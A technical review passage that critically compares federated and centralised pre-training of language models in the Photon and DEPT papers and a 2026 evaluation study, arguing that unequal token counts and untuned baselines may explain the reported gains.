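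*Photon* (Sani, Iacob et al., 2024) reports a much larger lead for federated training. Each site trained for 500 local steps per round, and the server then averaged the weights without momentum. The table gives perplexity on C4.

| Parameters | Sites | Centralised | Federated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 8 | 23.2 | 20.1 |
| 3 billion | 4 | 18.2 | 15.7 |
| 7 billion | 4 | 16.6 | 13.8 |

The reported reduction was 13.8% for the 3-billion-parameter model and 16.9% for the 7-billion-parameter one. But each site held a random share of C4, so the sites' data differed only by chance, and differences between silos can't explain the reduction. The test text also came from C4 rather than from another corpus.

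A likelier cause is that the federated models processed more text. In the published settings, each site uses a batch as large as the centralised model's entire batch, and the federated and centralised models train for the same number of steps. With four sites, the federated model would see four times as much text.

The reported training times also suggest that the 7-billion-parameter model needed about twice as much text with federated training as with centralised training to reach the same perplexity. Federated training took 95.5 hours of computation and centralised training took 50.7. At the speeds that Sani and colleagues give, this is about 11,000 steps at each of four sites, or 44,000 batches in total, against 21,900 batches for the centralised model. Federated training still finished sooner, in 95.6 hours against 147.9, because the comparison assumed a slow link over which centralised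 training would spend 97 hours exchanging gradients.

The centralised baseline doesn't seem to have been tuned separately at these sizes either. Federated and centralised training used the same maximum step size and schedule, starting from an existing recipe for centralised training. That recipe may suit centralised training well, but a fair baseline would also need a larger batch or more steps to process as much text as the federated model.

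Sani and colleagues did use different kinds of text in a smaller experiment with 125-million-parameter models, where sites held academic papers, web pages, Wikipedia articles or books. Training went much as it did with randomly divided text when all sites took part in every round, but it fluctuated more when only some did. They tested these models on C4, one of the four training sources, so the experiment didn't measure performance on an unseen domain.

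### Sixteen kinds of text as silos

In *DEPT*, Iacob, Sani and colleagues (2024) tested models on unseen text. They took 16 sources from The Pile, a large collection that includes Wikipedia, court opinions, computer code and emails, and treated each source as a silo. In every round, they trained a copy of the model on each of four randomly chosen sources for 500 steps, and the server averaged the results. They tested on an unseen domain, the Ubuntu IRC chat logs. In a second experiment, they used eight languages as silos, with three per round, and tested on Greek, Hindi and German.

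DEPT also changes how the sites share the embedding, a table that holds a row of numbers for each token in the model's vocabulary. The rest of the model, the transformer body, processes these numbers. Sources can need very different parts of the table. The mathematics source, for example, uses only 11,090 of the 50,257 tokens. DEPT has three main variants:

- **GLOB** averages the whole model, including the embedding, so it is essentially FedAvg.
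- **TRIM** gives each source only the rows for tokens that it uses. The server averages each row over the sources that have it.
- **SPEC** averages only the body, and each source keeps its own embedding. In a version called SPEC-OPT, each source also has its own vocabulary.

SPEC doesn't produce a shared embedding, so its model isn't ready to use on general text. Iacob and colleagues therefore gave it a new, randomly initialised embedding and continued training. This final stage made up 15 to 19% of all training steps, and they applied it to the other models too, for a fair comparison. It used the combined text of all the sources. A real federation couldn't do this with private text and would need a suitable public collection instead.

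These perplexities are for models with 350 million parameters and new embeddings. Standard training with uniform sampling draws equally on every source, while proportional sampling draws on each according to its size. The final stage used proportional sampling for all models.

| Training | Average over 16 training sources | Ubuntu IRC |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, uniform sampling | 49.3 | 163.6 |
| Standard, proportional sampling | 33.0 | 99.0 |
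| GLOB | 27.7 | 94.8 |
| TRIM | 29.4 | 95.7 |
| SPEC | 28.6 | 97.6 |
| SPEC-OPT | 27.6 | 88.6 |

All the DEPT variants beat both kinds of standard training. The GLOB variant shares one embedding, as standard training does, so comparing the two isolates the effect of silos from the change to the embeddings. The closest match to GLOB is standard training with uniform sampling, because DEPT also chooses sources with equal probability. GLOB did about as well as SPEC-OPT on the training sources, so separate embeddings and vocabularies added almost nothing there, though SPEC-OPT did better on Ubuntu IRC.

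### New embeddings and trained embeddings

GLOB and standard training already produce a shared embedding, so there is normally no reason to discard it. Iacob and colleagues also ran the final stage with the trained embeddings left in place, and the result on unseen text changed:

| Embedding | Sampling in final stage | Training sources, standard uniform | Training sources, GLOB | Ubuntu IRC, standard uniform | Ubuntu IRC, GLOB |
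|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | Proportional | 49.3 | 27.7 | 163.6 | 94.8 |
| New | Uniform | 28.4 | 23.6 | 72.9 | 58.8 |
| Trained | Proportional | 20.3 | 18.6 | 54.1 | 61.2 |
| Trained | Uniform | 19.7 | 19.4 | 51.6 | 58.2 |

With trained embeddings, GLOB was still slightly better than uniform standard training on the training sources, but its perplexity on Ubuntu IRC was 13% higher. With 125 million parameters, the difference on Ubuntu IRC was 33% (90.7 against 68.4). Among the 350-million-parameter models, standard training with proportional sampling and a trained embedding had the lowest perplexity on Ubuntu IRC, at 43.1. The best DEPT result was 47.6, from TRIM.

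Iacob and colleagues conclude that DEPT produces a better transformer body, and that differences in sampling explain its weaker results with trained embeddings. Another explanation is that DEPT's models are better at adapting. A model with a new embedding has to relearn how to represent every token, so the test partly measures how well the body supports further training. Like Reptile, DEPT takes many steps on one source at a time, which may favour weights that adapt quickly. A model that adapts well is useful to someone who will train it further, but it won't necessarily do better on unseen text without that training.

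Even the results with new embeddings may overstate the benefit of silos. If each of the four sources used the full batch of 256 sequences, as the published settings suggest, DEPT processed about 28 billion tokens before the final stage, compared with about 7 billion for standard training. DEPT also used a larger step size. Standard training was unstable at that size, so Iacob and colleagues lowered it until training could finish, to half of DEPT's value with uniform sampling and two thirds with proportional sampling. They did not tune the baselines' batch size or gradient clipping, though doing so might have allowed larger steps.

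They also trained models on one source each, then gave them new embeddings and the same final stage. Over all 17 sources, including Ubuntu IRC, the model that started on Wikipedia alone averaged 33.9, compared with 36.9 for standard training with proportional sampling and 31.6 for GLOB. Before the final stage, the Wikipedia model had taken only about a quarter as many steps as the standard model. Less training on less varied text seems unlikely to give a better model, so the standard models probably had some other handicap in this test. One possibility is their lower step size, which could have slowed the learning of a new embedding.

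One control suggests that differences between the sources matter. When Iacob and colleagues divided C4 at random among the sites, DEPT and standard training reached similar training perplexities, so local steps and averaging alone gave no clear gain. The silos may have helped on The Pile because standard training worked poorly on such a varied mixture, but the C4 comparison didn't test the models on an unseen source.

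The language experiment was more favourable to GLOB. With trained embeddings, its average perplexity on the three unseen languages was 965, compared with 1,150 for standard training with uniform sampling. Most of the gain was on Hindi, which is closely related to Urdu, one of the training languages. But standard training did slightly better than GLOB, at 943, when it used a compromise between uniform and proportional sampling. All of these perplexities are high, so none of the models could predict the new languages well.

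### How further training hides differences

*Evaluating Federated Pre-Training* (Großer, Heuer and colleagues, 2026) examines whether tests after further training can still reveal which model had the better pre-training. It compares one pooled model with 26 federated ones, all with 16 million parameters. All were trained on the same 105 million tokens from eight sources in The Pile, divided among 800 sites for the federated models. The federated models differed in how the researchers chose their training settings.

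On held-out text from the same sites, the pooled model had a perplexity of 89, and the federated models ranged from 216 to 384. Großer and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. The pooled model scored 51.9, and the federated models scored between 50.0 and 53.1. Models with no pre-training scored between 50.9 and 52.6, so at this size the GLUE score is almost no use for judging pre-training.

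Freezing the model and training only its final layer didn't restore the ranking. Großer and colleagues report a correlation of 0.42 between these GLUE scores and perplexity, the highest among their fine-tuning tests. Because lower perplexity and higher GLUE scores are better, a useful test should give a negative correlation. The positive correlation means that models with worse perplexity tended to score slightly better on GLUE.

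When the models were ranked by perplexity on GLUE's text without any further training, the ranking had a correlation of 0.93 with their ranking on the original test text. After continued pre-training on GLUE's text, the correlation was −0.14.

These models were tiny, and larger ones may keep more of their differences after fine-tuning. In DEPT's tests with new embeddings, GLOB reached 72% accuracy on MNLI, one of the GLUE tasks, compared with 60% and 68% for the two kinds of standard training. But DEPT's perplexities on Ubuntu IRC show how much the final stage can affect the ranking. A more direct test would measure perplexity on Ubuntu IRC after federated training but before any training on pooled text. This is possible with GLOB and TRIM because both already have a shared embedding.
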